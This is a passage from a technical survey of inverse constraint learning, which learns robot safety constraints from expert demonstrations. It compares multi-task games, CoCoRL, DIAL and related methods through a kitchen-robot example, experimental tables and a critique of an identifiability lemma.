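Learning one constraint per errand and then taking the maximum of the five keeps every spurious ban, because a tile counts as unsafe if any of the constraints forbids it. The constraint from the first errand forbids D3, so D3 stays forbidden no matter how many trips to the pan are demonstrated.

Averaging fails in a less obvious way. Policies usually keep some randomness, so suppose that on each of the other errands the learner strays once onto every tile that the errand does not involve. The constraints for the jar errand and three of the other four then give D3 a score of 1, because the learner has been there and the expert has not. Only the constraint for the pan errand gives it 0, so the average is 0.8, well above the cut-off. Pooling the same visits gives 15 by the learners and 10 by the experts, for a score of 0.2. Averaging gives a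 constraint based on a single stray step as much weight as one based on ten expert trips, whereas pooling compares the total numbers of visits.

If the learners never stray, the four constraints with no data on a tile might all default to 0. C3 and D3 would then both average 0.2, so the cut-off would allow the robot to drive over the plates. Taking the minimum instead of the average would forbid a tile only if all five constraints do. This would give the right answer for these tiles when the learners stray, but a single network with a low output on C3, perhaps for lack of data, would let the robot drive over the plates on every errand.

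### The ant maze

Kim and colleagues tested the multi-task method on a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, that has to cross a maze. The ant can walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurs a cost of 1 that the learner does not observe. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column of the maze and two possible starting points on the left. The researchers trained expert policies with the true walls as a constraint and gave the learner demonstrations of all ten tasks.

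After a single round, the learned policies matched the experts in both reward and violations, averaged over the ten tasks and three random seeds. Recovering the layout of the walls took more rounds, and the learned constraint still matched it only approximately. The policies could behave well on the demonstrated tasks before the constraint was right everywhere, because a route can be safe even if the constraint is wrong about places the route does not pass through.

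To draw the learned map, the researchers sampled 100,000 points in each cell of the maze, averaged the network's output, and marked the cell as a wall if the average exceeded 0.5. The map learned from a single task had false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking their average or maximum did not produce a reasonable map either. Only the network trained on the pooled data produced a map close to the real walls.

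The test was easier than controlling a walking robot might suggest, because most of it was finding a route through a grid of 100 cells. A planner divided the maze into this ten-by-ten grid and computed waypoints, which a low-level controller followed. The controller had been trained beforehand to walk in each of the four compass directions, so the researchers did not train a full policy from scratch for each goal. The learner had also seen demonstrations for every goal on which it was tested. The experiment therefore shows that a constraint learned from pooled demonstrations can explain ten tasks at once, but it does not measure performance on a new task. Kim and colleagues address new tasks in theory, with a lemma on identifying the constraint and a theorem about average safety over tasks of the same kind.

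Research on rewards also supports pooling tasks. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split a robot's reward into a known part for the task and an unknown part that all tasks share, such as a preferred speed for the arm. They argue that a shared reward can express mild preferences, such as not wasting electricity, that a strict ban cannot. When they learned this reward from one of five manipulation tasks and used it to train new policies, the arm reached 82 to 93 per cent of the target speed on that task but only 20 to 50 per cent on the other four. They report that a reward learned from many tasks at once did transfer. Their method differs from that of Kim and colleagues, but the failure appears to have a similar cause, which is that a learner with only one task cannot separate the expert's general habits from what that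 task happened to require.

### Tests with one task and with noisy experts

Kim and colleagues also ran the game with a single task, using the ant on open ground. In one test, the ant's speed had to stay at or below 0.75. In the other, the ant had to stay on one side of a slanted line. They restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of the speed or the position, so the learner only had to find the function's parameters. It recovered both limits almost exactly. Knowing the constraint's form in advance can thus partly substitute for the additional tasks used in the maze.

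The researchers then repeated both tests with worse experts, adding random noise to every action. The learned limits were no longer exact, but the resulting policies earned more than the noisy experts and were just as safe. Their single-task theorem predicts this result because it compares the learner with the expert, not with the best possible policy.

They also compared their method with the approach of Chou and colleagues, averaging over three seeds. The table gives the error in the learned limit, and the reward and cost relative to the expert's. A negative cost means the learner was safer than the expert.

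| Test and method | Error in the limit | Reward relative to the expert | Cost relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, game after 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, game after 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, adapted Chou method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed, game after 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, game after 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, adapted Chou method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

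After ten rounds, the game found both limits more accurately than the adapted method and came closer to the expert's level of safety, although it still violated the limit slightly more than the expert in the speed test. After one round of the speed test, it was no more accurate than the adapted method and violated the limit more. Most of its advantage in that test seems to come from repetition. Each new policy shows where the current constraint is still too loose, whereas the adapted method collects its examples only once.

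The comparison is weaker evidence about the original 2018 method, because Kim and colleagues tested an adapted version. Sampling trajectories was impractical for tasks this long, so they searched over policies instead and kept the trajectories that had higher reward than the expert's. They also replaced the integer programme with the regression from their own method. The adapted version therefore lacks the original's safeguard against labelling every state on a shortcut as a hazard.

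All these results date from 2023 and come from simulation. Kim and colleagues left real-world problems such as off-road driving to future work, and acknowledged that the inner loop can take a lot of computation because every round requires a constrained policy for every task. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods often need exploration that can itself be unsafe. In the first round in the kitchen, the learner has not yet learned to avoid C3, so it will drive over the plates. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would need another way to try out its policies.

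### From a learned constraint to a safety filter

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, adapt the method to robots that already have a controller for their task but no protection against hazards. A control barrier function B(x) is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. It comes with the condition

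dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function that is zero when B is zero. The robot may approach the edge, but only at a rate that falls to zero as it gets there. A safety filter checks each command from the existing controller against this condition. If a command would break it, the filter substitutes the closest command that does not.

Designing a barrier function normally requires a description of what the robot must avoid. Yang and Sibai instead learn the function from demonstrations. They run the existing controller with the current filter, train a constraint network to distinguish the resulting states from the expert's, and use that network to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe. They then train a neural network on these labels to serve as the barrier function, and repeat the cycle. The filter replaces constrained reinforcement learning in the inner loop.

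This use depends on a result from *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025). Under ideal conditions, the learned constraint covers both the hazard and every state from which the machine can no longer avoid it, such as moving toward a nearby wall at high speed. A barrier function has to exclude those states too.

Yang and Sibai tested the filter in four simulations and compared it with one trained on the true safety labels. The figures are percentages of runs.

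| Simulation | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

The researchers describe the two filters as comparable. That is fair for the first three simulations, but the quadrotor crashed about eleven times as often with the learned labels. Part of the gap came from a shortcut in training. To save time, the researchers trained the barrier function only in the last round and chose commands from a coarse grid before then. Without this shortcut, the quadrotor crashed in 9.3 per cent of runs. With two earlier methods that also learn barrier functions from demonstrations, it crashed in 66 and 75 per cent of runs.

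This version is still over-cautious. The point robot's demonstrations were mostly around an obstacle in the middle of the floor, and the constraint network marked the outlying floor as forbidden too. The results were also sensitive to the cut-off between safe and unsafe, which the researchers set separately for each simulation, from 0.3 to 0.6. Under the kitchen's formula, a cut-off of 0.3 forbids states that the learners visit about twice as often as the experts, and 0.6 forbids those they visit four times as often. Yang and Sibai explain how to extend their algorithm to several tasks but did not test the extension.

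### Rules about the order of events

Some rules concern a sequence of events rather than a single state. A robot at a crossing must wait until the light turns green, and whether it may move depends on what has happened so far. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) keeps the game of Kim and colleagues but replaces the neural network with formulas in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Its constraint player is a genetic algorithm that starts with a population of simple formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones.

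A formula's score is the share of the learners' past trajectories that violate it, or zero if any expert trajectory violates it. This keeps the strict filter that the regression of Kim and colleagues had softened. Cho and colleagues also penalise long formulas, since a complicated enough formula could allow only the demonstrated trajectories. In four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, their method had the lowest violation scores of the methods compared. A person can also read and check the resulting formula, which is much harder with a neural network.

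### Over-caution without additional tasks

Without demonstrations of other tasks, the learner has to limit over-caution in some other way. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) attributes part of the over-caution to methods that judge a whole trajectory by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe. A trajectory of 20 fairly familiar steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being safe, then has a probability of only 0.12, so it looks unsafe.

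The SafeQIL algorithm judges each state separately, without producing an explicit constraint. A classifier estimates how likely it is that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The less likely this is, the more a penalty replaces the task's reward. The algorithm also limits the estimated value of an unfamiliar state based on a demonstrated one, so that a large expected reward cannot easily outweigh doubts about safety. An agent that has entered unfamiliar states can still earn reward by returning to familiar ones.

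Papadopoulos and Vouros trained SafeQIL and several other methods on 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. One of the other methods, VICRL, estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. In a task where a car has to press buttons, VICRL had an average safety cost of 35 but a reward of −14, which the researchers count as failing the task. SafeQIL had a reward of −4 and a cost of 70, with large differences between the three seeds. The human demonstrators had a reward of 14 and no safety cost. In a task with only a boundary to respect, VICRL earned about the same reward as SafeQIL with less than a fifth of the safety cost.

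SafeQIL thus reduces over-caution on some tasks, but it commits violations that the human demonstrators avoided. The experiments did not include the multi-task method, so they do not show which approach works better. SafeQIL also learns a policy for one task, without a separate constraint that could be reused on another.

### What the tasks must have in common

Multi-task inverse constraint learning assumes that the learner knows each task's reward and that all tasks share the same dynamics and the same constraint. The set of candidate constraints must also include the true constraint or one close to it.

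If a rule has exceptions, the method is likely to miss it. Suppose the robot must never touch the oven except when it is baking. The baking expert's demonstrations violate a general ban on touching the oven, so the filter discards the ban for every other errand. The filter would keep a candidate that includes the exception, but only if the learner's description of the state includes whether the robot is baking. Differences in dynamics between robots can cause the same error. If some demonstrations came from a taller robot that can pass over the plates unharmed, they would clear C3 for the robot that cannot.

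Pooling does not always correct a spurious ban that comes from a mistake about the rewards. An expert's preference for aisle B on one errand matters less once other errands take the expert elsewhere. But if every expert dislikes the wet floor, the learners will cross it in task after task while the experts avoid it, so each additional task adds evidence for a ban. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by training the experts on the same rewards they gave the learner. With human demonstrators, someone would have to write down those rewards correctly for every task. Convex constraint learning removes this requirement by building a safe set from the demonstrations alone.

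## Learning shared constraints when the tasks' rewards are unknown

If the learner knows that the kitchen expert wants to save steps, a six-step route instead of a four-step one suggests a hazard. Without that knowledge, the learner can conclude little from the detour, because the expert may have walked through aisle B to check on the oven. The recording would look the same whether aisle C was forbidden or the expert had no reason to go there. The learner still knows that the tiles on the demonstrated route are safe, but however many safe demonstrations it sees, it can no longer rule out that every other tile is safe too.

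Recordings without a known reward are common. Traffic data show where people drove, but seldom why they chose a route or how much they cared about speed. If the drivers were careful, we can infer only that what they did was allowed. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds a safe set from this fact alone, using a method called convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning (CoCoRL).

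### Mixtures of safe behaviour

CoCoRL describes each expert's policy by a few features, such as the time spent at high speed. The feature expectation f(π) is the average total of each feature when the robot follows policy π, with later steps counting slightly less. The method assumes that every rule is a limit on a weighted sum of these totals:

w · f(π) ≤ ξ

The learner knows the features, but not the weights w, the limits ξ or the number of rules.

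Suppose that a kitchen robot's motor heats up when it drives fast and when it stands near the stove. In each hour, the robot may spend at most 12 minutes driving fast, at most 12 near the stove, and at most 18 on the two together. The learner knows none of this. It sees three experts with different jobs:

| Expert | Fast minutes | Stove minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 0 | 0 |
| Waiter | 12 | 6 |
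| Cook | 6 | 12 |

On a graph with fast minutes on one axis and stove minutes on the other, each of the three experts is a point. A robot that acts as the waiter half the time and as the cook the other half averages 9 minutes of each. This must be safe, because if two policies respect a limit on a weighted sum, so does their average. The same holds for any mixture of the three experts. These mixtures fill the triangle between the points, which is their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy inside the hull is safe as long as the experts are safe, even if the experts are not optimal.

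The sides of the hull then serve as the learned constraints. In the example there are three:

- fast minutes plus stove minutes ≤ 18;
- stove minutes ≥ half of fast minutes;
- fast minutes ≥ half of stove minutes.

The limit of 18 is a real rule. The other two are spurious, and the second makes no sense, since it requires a robot that drives fast to stay near the stove. They arise because no expert drove fast without also working near the stove. To perform a new task, the learner maximises the new reward subject to these three constraints, using ordinary constrained reinforcement learning.

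For a courier who earns a point for each fast minute and loses one for each stove minute, the best policy in the triangle is the waiter's, which scores 6. The best policy that the true rules allow is 12 fast minutes and none by the stove, which scores 12, but the learner cannot safely choose it. Lindner and colleagues also prove that for any policy outside the hull, some set of rules would forbid that policy and still have led all the experts to behave as they did. The hull is therefore the largest set that demonstrations alone can guarantee to be safe.

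If the experts are exactly optimal for some unknown reward that is linear in the features, the learner can also prove that some behaviour is unsafe. One example is a policy with 15 fast minutes and 6 stove minutes. It equals the waiter's point plus a sixth of the step from the dishwasher's point to the waiter's and a sixth of the step from the cook's point to the waiter's. The waiter liked their own point at least as well as the other two, and better than at least one of them. Because the reward is linear, they would have liked this policy even better, so a safety rule must forbid it. The courier's ideal of 12 fast minutes and 0 stove minutes is in neither the safe region nor the provably unsafe one. Even without knowing the reward, the learner can thus get some of the evidence from shortcuts the experts didn't take, but the argument fails if the waiter was only roughly optimal.

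The learner estimates each expert's averages from a limited number of recordings, so the hull may extend slightly beyond the true safe set. Halving the tolerated excess takes roughly four times as many recordings per expert. A stricter version keeps only the points that would lie in the hull under every plausible value of the averages, but this set may be empty when there are few recordings.

### Convergence for optimal and noisy experts

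More demonstrations can only enlarge the hull. Lindner and colleagues measure what is still missing by the regret, which is the reward of the best truly safe policy minus that of the best policy in the hull. They assume that rewards are linear in the features, that each expert is optimal, and that the new task's reward comes from the same distribution as the experts' rewards. If the true safe set has at most N corners, the chance of any regret on a new task is at most p once the number of demonstrations reaches

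k ≥ log(p/N) / log(1 − p/N)

The true safe set in the kitchen has five corners: the three experts' points, 12 fast minutes with no stove minutes, and 12 stove minutes with no fast minutes. For a 10 per cent chance of regret, the formula gives 194 demonstrations. This is cautious, since 11 would be enough if each corner were equally likely to be the best one for a task. But the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

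A second theorem covers noisy experts, who choose among safe policies with a probability that rises exponentially with reward. Its bound is too large to be useful in practice. With two features, a discount of 0.9 per step and a noise parameter of 1, the bound for the kitchen is about 1.9 billion demonstrations. The proof also treats a probability density as a probability. If policies can vary continuously, a noisy expert will come close to a corner but almost never hit it exactly, so regret should shrink towards zero without reaching it after any fixed number of demonstrations.

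### Why a shared penalty cannot replace the constraints

Lindner and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions to prove that a seemingly simpler method can fail. That method pools the demonstrations and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a penalty that all the tasks share. For example, a robot might be allowed to use each of two lifts for at most half of its trips. If it keeps no record of earlier trips, it can comply only by tossing a coin every time.

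Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the coin toss optimal. This reward must be equal for the two lifts, since otherwise the robot would always take the better one. But then always taking the left lift is optimal too, so a robot trained on the inferred reward may do that and break the rule.

Pooling tasks makes the problem worse. Suppose both lifts earn the same reward in one task, but the right lift earns 1 point more in another. For the coin toss to be optimal in both tasks, the penalty must be equal for both lifts in the first task and 1 point higher for the right lift in the second. No single penalty satisfies both conditions, even if the learner knows both rewards.

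Kim and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to their known-reward game, because the game scales the learned constraint separately for each task. A penalty of 1 on the right lift works in that game if its weight is 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. This solution would fail if a third task favoured the left lift, since the weights cannot be negative. The game would then need a separate constraint function for each lift's limit.

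The impossibility result applies to limits on how often something may happen. For an outright ban, such as the one on C3, a large enough penalty can make all the demonstrated behaviour optimal, but the same penalty may be too small for a new task.

### Gridworlds and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They compared it with three forms of inverse reinforcement learning. The first averaged the rewards inferred from each demonstration, the second inferred a shared penalty, and the third inferred a shared penalty when given the experts' rewards. They also compared it with an idealised imitator that stored the experts' exact policies and used whichever earned the most reward on the new task.

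Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL was consistently safe and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. None of the three forms of inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies, even the one that was given the rewards. CoCoRL also stayed safe when the researchers moved the goals, and when they trained it on a grid where one action in five was random and tested it on a grid with no random actions. The imitator broke the constraints in the latter test. Transferring in this direction is easier because an agent on the second grid can visit the same states as one on the first by sometimes acting at random, whereas the reverse may be impossible.

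The second test used a simulated four-way junction. The demonstrations came from optimised driving controllers with different destinations and different preferences about speed and heading. Four limits applied to all of them:

| Event | Permitted share of time steps |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit | 20% |
| Driving too close to another car | 20% |
| Being in a collision | 5% |
| Being off the road | 10% |

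"Safe" in this experiment therefore means staying within these allowances, which include some collisions.

The researchers tested the learned constraints on the same kinds of task, on a new task and in new traffic. For the new task, the experts turned only left or right, and the learner had to go straight on. For the new traffic, the learner trained among defensive drivers and drove among aggressive ones. Averaged over five seeds, CoCoRL stayed within the limits in all three settings, and it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. Learners that used inferred penalties earned reasonable rewards but often drove unsafely. They usually avoided crashes, which also reduced the reward, but not speeding or tailgating. Their violations became much more frequent on the new task, which Lindner and colleagues say was probably because the size of the penalty no longer suited the reward.

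When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it. CoCoRL then fell back on keeping the car still before the junction, which earned no reward but accounts for part of the method's safety record. Every policy the optimiser did find in the hull was within the true limits. One CoCoRL experiment took about 5 hours, compared with 20 for inverse reinforcement learning, which has to solve a new planning problem each time it updates the inferred reward.

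### Does CoCoRL only replay its experts?

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and makes the learner replay what the experts did. They argue that it therefore "cannot meaningfully generalize" and may do very badly on a new task.

The convergence theorem is compatible with this, because its proof obtains zero regret only when the demonstrations already include a best policy for the new task. If none of the experts are couriers, the courier's corner has zero probability and drops out of the calculation, so the robot may keep scoring 6 instead of 12 however many waiters and cooks it watches. Mixing demonstrated policies doesn't help when rewards are linear, because a linear reward always reaches its highest value in the hull at a corner, and every corner is a demonstrated policy. This matches the grid results, where CoCoRL performed exactly as well as the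 imitator when the dynamics stayed the same, including with new goals.

At the junction, the car could learn to go straight on from experts who only turned because the researchers had reduced the features to the four unwanted events: speeding, tailgating, collisions and driving off the road. The hull limited only how often these events happened, so the car could go anywhere as long as its mixture of them resembled the experts'. The full description had nine features, one of which recorded whether the car had reached its goal by going straight. That feature was zero in every demonstration, so a hull built from all nine would have forbidden going straight. Lindner and colleagues say the method also works with all the features but needs more, and more varied, demonstrations to learn that the others are harmless.

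How well CoCoRL generalises thus depends on the features. If they record every state and action, it can offer only mixtures of what the experts did, as Kim and colleagues say. If they are a short list of hazards, the robot can act in new ways, but someone has to supply that list. A robot whose features cover speed and heat but not crockery will keep its motor within safe limits but won't avoid breaking plates.

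### A distribution of constraints with an adjustable risk level

CoCoRL has no setting for how cautious the learner should be. If all the experts keep unusually far from the car in front, the hull makes the learner do the same. *DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) addresses this kind of bias by learning a range of judgements about how safe a trajectory is and choosing how pessimistic to be once the new task is known.

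Their constraint network takes a trajectory and produces a Beta distribution, which describes the possible values of a number between 0 and 1. Here that number is the probability that the trajectory is safe. To turn the distribution into a single score, they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of its lowest part:

CVaR_λ = the average of the values in the lowest fraction λ of the distribution

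With λ = 1, this is the ordinary average, and a smaller λ gives more weight to lower safety values. Suppose two trajectories both have an average safety of 0.8. The first has a Beta distribution with parameters 40 and 10, so its values lie close to 0.8. The second has a much wider Beta distribution, with parameters 4 and 1. With λ = 1 they score the same, but with λ = 0.1 the first scores about 0.7 and the second only 0.45, so a cautious robot would prefer the first.

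Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to score the experts' trajectories from several tasks higher than the learner's. Each update uses a new random λ so that the network works at every level of caution. Meanwhile, the learner's policy gets a bonus for visiting a wide range of states. Yoo and Seo say they assume the tasks' rewards are known, but their step-by-step procedure for this stage does not use them. In the second stage, the network stays fixed and the policy trains on the new task's reward, with 1 − CVaR_λ as its cost.

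Exploring widely removes the need to know what each expert wanted, but it also makes the network more likely to forbid places that the experts had no reason to visit. Demonstrations of varied tasks reduce this problem, and a higher λ can make the robot less cautious afterwards. Yoo and Seo recommend a high λ when the experts stayed far from the hazards and a low one when they passed close by. They choose λ by trying several values. Outside a simulator, a user would need an independent way to tell which value was safe, since a good reward may just mean that λ was too high.

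They tested the method on the same junction, with the same four kinds of unwanted event, so the network had to learn only the limit for each one. The new task combined both earlier changes. After demonstrations of left and right turns, the car had to go straight on through aggressive traffic. With few demonstrations, CoCoRL did slightly better. With more, the new method earned more reward and broke fewer limits, while CoCoRL hardly improved. The car reached its goal about 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining runs, congestion or collisions among the other cars blocked its way until time ran out.

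CoCoRL looks worse in this comparison than in the original experiments, perhaps partly because Yoo and Seo counted the share of individual runs that exceeded a limit. CoCoRL's guarantee covers only the average over runs, so a policy can satisfy it even if many individual runs exceed the limit.

They also transferred constraints to new rewards in four simulated control tasks. The table compares their method with an average of separately inferred rewards and an average of separately inferred constraints. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

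| Task | Cost limit | Averaged rewards | Averaged constraints | Adjustable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 0.5 | 74.2 / 4.26 | 36.2 / 0.64 | 92.9 / 0.41 |
| Balancing a pole | 5 | 695 / 99.4 | 694 / 86.1 | 693 / 3.66 |
| Avoiding a hazard zone | 10 | 215 / 98.7 | 210 / 74.7 | 213 / 4.32 |
| Reaching random goals | 25 | 13.3 / 34.3 | 7.08 / 27.5 | 10.55 / 20.3 |

Only the method with adjustable risk kept the cost below the limit in all four tasks, and it lost little reward except in the last. But the competing methods were weak. Averaging separate constraints works badly for reasons unrelated to risk levels. Yoo and Seo did not include the pooled constraint of Kim and colleagues, and they left out CoCoRL because these tasks had no ready-made list of features. The results therefore do not show how much of the gain came from the distribution and how much from learning one constraint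 jointly.

More demonstrations did not always make the first stage safer. In the pole task, the average cost rose from 0.03 with one demonstration to 1.37 with 50, as the policy explored slightly more. The cost was still lower than with the other two methods.

### What each method needs and how it errs

| Method | Rewards it must know | Other requirements | Likely spurious constraints | Likely missed hazards |
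|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Kim and colleagues | Those of all demonstrated tasks and the new one | A simulator or another way to try out policies | Things the experts avoid out of an unrecorded preference | Hazards that never stand in the way of a higher reward |
| CoCoRL | Only that of the new task | Safe demonstrations; features in which the rules are linear | Any combination of features outside the experts' range | Hazards missing from the features |
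| Adjustable risk | That of the new task; the first-stage procedure uses none | A way to explore; a suitable λ | Places the experts had no reason to visit, especially with a low λ | Rare dangers, if λ is too high |

CoCoRL doesn't need the rewards, but it is no better than the known-reward game at distinguishing a shared preference from a constraint. If every expert dislikes the wet floor and the features record time spent there, the hull rules out crossing it, as the known-reward game would. The ban disappears as soon as one expert crosses the wet floor, whatever their reason.

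But adding every demonstration to the hull is dangerous when one is unsafe. Suppose a careless courier drives fast for 18 minutes and avoids the stove. CoCoRL adds this point to the hull, along with every mixture of it and the older points, allowing the robot to drive fast for up to 18 minutes an hour. Further safe demonstrations cannot undo this, because they never shrink the hull.

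## How many demonstrated tasks are enough

Often the learner has no say in which tasks it sees. A household robot watches whatever errands its owners happen to run, and each one shows that the tiles on the expert's route are safe. Suppose the expert crosses a particular safe tile on a fraction p of errands, and the errands are independent. The chance that the tile is still in doubt after K errands is

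(1 − p)^K

| Share of errands that cross the tile | Errands needed to cut the doubt to 5% | Chance of doubt after 10 errands | Chance that the next errand crosses the tile while it is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 11% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 59 | 60% | 3.0% |
| 0.02 | 149 | 82% | 1.6% |

For a 95 per cent chance of clearing one rarely used tile, roughly 3/p errands are needed, where p is the fraction of errands on which experts cross it. Clearing the whole floor takes more errands. For the same chance of clearing all 19 safe tiles in the kitchen, 27 errands are enough if experts cross each tile on one errand in five, and 295 are enough if they cross each on one in fifty.

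The last column shows why a robot can often work well long before that. Tiles that stay in doubt for a long time are mostly ones that few errands need. After ten errands, the chance that a given tile is still in doubt and the next errand crosses it is at most 3.5 per cent, whatever p is. But these chances add up over a large floor.

K is the number of different tasks, so demonstrating the same task again adds nothing. Different tasks also tend to resemble each other, which slows learning further. Even when the tasks vary, each additional one helps less, as on the 5×5 grid.

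The formula does not describe how quickly the learner finds hazards. To prove that C3 is unsafe, the learner needed the original detour and two more errands that showed C2 and C4 to be safe. A single trip from C2 to C4 would have been enough, because C3 is the only tile between them.

### One expert for every state-action pair

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which demonstrations identify the constraint completely. They write an expert's occupancy measure as a list of numbers ρ and the true constraint as a list of costs c*, so the expert's average cost is ρ · c*, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the tolerance is zero, an expert who presses right up against the constraint has

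ρ · c* = 0

Each such expert therefore supplies one equation for the unknown costs. There are |S||A| of these costs, the number of states times the number of actions. By analogy with the number of points that fix a plane, Kim and colleagues conclude that |S||A| experts are enough. Their lemma has these conditions:

- the experts are distinct, and each is optimal for its own task;
- each would have earned more without the constraint;
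- each occupancy measure lies in the interior of the set of achievable ones, so that only the constraint holds the expert back;
- no expert's occupancy measure is a mixture of the others'.

By the lemma, c* is then the only list of costs, up to scaling, that gives zero when multiplied by the difference between any two experts' occupancy measures. This would take 80 experts in the kitchen, which has 20 tiles and four moves on each, and 400 in a ten-by-ten maze with four moves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are strong.

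### Why the lemma cannot hold as stated

The entries of any occupancy measure add up to 1, since they are shares of time. The entries of the difference between two occupancy measures therefore add up to 0, so multiplying that difference by a list of costs that are all 1 always gives zero. This constant list passes the lemma's test whatever the experts do. c* cannot itself be constant, because every policy would then have the same nonzero cost and no expert could have a cost of zero. There are therefore always at least two independent solutions, c* and the constant list.

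The robot that chooses between two lifts is the smallest example of the problem. Suppose the robot can use the left lift for at most half its trips, and the right lift has no limit. We can write this as a cost of 1 for the left lift and −1 for the right, with a tolerance of zero. There is one state and there are two actions, so the lemma requires two distinct experts who reach the limit exactly. But the only policy that does so is to use each lift exactly half the time, so there can't be a second such expert.

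Further solutions come from the fact that a robot can leave a tile only as often as it arrives there or starts there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write these flow conditions for the usual discounted model, in which each later step counts slightly less, by a factor γ. Their subject is rewards, but the same algebra applies to costs. Give every state s an arbitrary number η(s), and change the costs to

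c′(s, a) = c*(s, a) + η(s) − γ · (the average of η over the next state)

Along any trajectory, nearly all the added terms cancel because each step adds back what the previous step subtracted, leaving only the value of η at the start. If every errand starts from the same place, the change adds the same amount to the cost of every policy, so it can't be detected by comparing policies. The value of η can be chosen freely for each state, and the constant list is the special case in which all these values are equal.

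The lemma's requirement that experts lie in the interior of the achievable set also excludes the simplest kind of constraint, an outright ban. If C3 is banned, every law-abiding expert spends no time there and so lies on the boundary. For soft limits, a theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour implies that the reward of an optimal expert in the interior must be a multiple of the cost itself, apart from terms that cancel like those above. Such an expert would want only to break plates, so all the "different" experts would be doing the same task. Experts who keep some randomness in every action avoid this problem, but they are not optimal for the task reward alone.

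### What tight demonstrations identify

A weaker version of the lemma's idea still holds. Suppose the experts act with some randomness, share a starting point, and are constrained by the same soft limit in sufficiently different ways. Counting the remaining unknowns then gives |S||A| − |S| experts, or 60 in the kitchen. Their demonstrations determine exactly which policies are within the limit, as long as the robot's dynamics and starting point stay the same. In the lift example, the count gives one expert, which is enough to reveal the limit of half.

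The costs of individual state-action pairs remain undetermined, because adding any of the terms that cancel leaves every verdict unchanged. Errands with different starting points can narrow down the costs, because the amount these terms add depends on where the errand starts. If the starting points covered every tile and the learner knew that the limit was zero, 79 suitable experts could determine the kitchen's costs up to scaling. The lemma's number is therefore almost right under these extra conditions, but the learner would have to use the occupancy measures themselves instead of their differences.

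The remaining ambiguity in the cost function is harmless until the surroundings change. Suppose the true cost is 1 for each step that the robot spends on C3. A learner might instead assign the cost to moving onto C3 from C2 or C4 and to staying there, but not to leaving. Apart from a negligible difference due to discounting, the two versions give every route the same total cost. Now suppose someone removes the counter between B3 and C3. Moving from B3 towards C3 used to leave the robot in place, so the second version gave that move a cost of zero. Under that version, the robot can now drive from aisle B over the plates and out the other side at zero cost.

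A cost that depends only on the tile would have prevented this mistake. Kim and colleagues trained networks of this kind, which scored states but not actions. This restriction removes most of the undetermined part without more tasks, but it is correct only if the rule concerns places alone. A rule against braking hard on a wet floor also depends on the action.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses the same ambiguity in learned rewards. Its method plans with the average of the rewards that, within chosen bounds, explain the expert's behavior equally well. This is a sensible compromise when someone has to choose a reward, but it does not narrow the set of possible rewards. For a safety rule, averaging could also give a dangerous move too low a penalty.

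### Evidence from more than one environment

Seeing experts in two versions of an environment can reveal an ambiguity to the learner before it causes harm. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) derives an exact condition for identifying the reward. It assumes that the experts share one reward, act in environments with different dynamics, and seek high reward while acting somewhat randomly. Demonstrations from one expert leave |S| numbers undetermined, one for each state. Because the same reward must also fit a second expert, adding that expert gives |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns, |S| for each expert.

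These equations determine the reward up to an added constant if and only if their matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where the rank is the number of independent equations. Whether it does depends on how the environments differ, and this is easy to check when the dynamics are known. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 for every pair. Two grids with 100 cells also met the condition, although they differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring cell.

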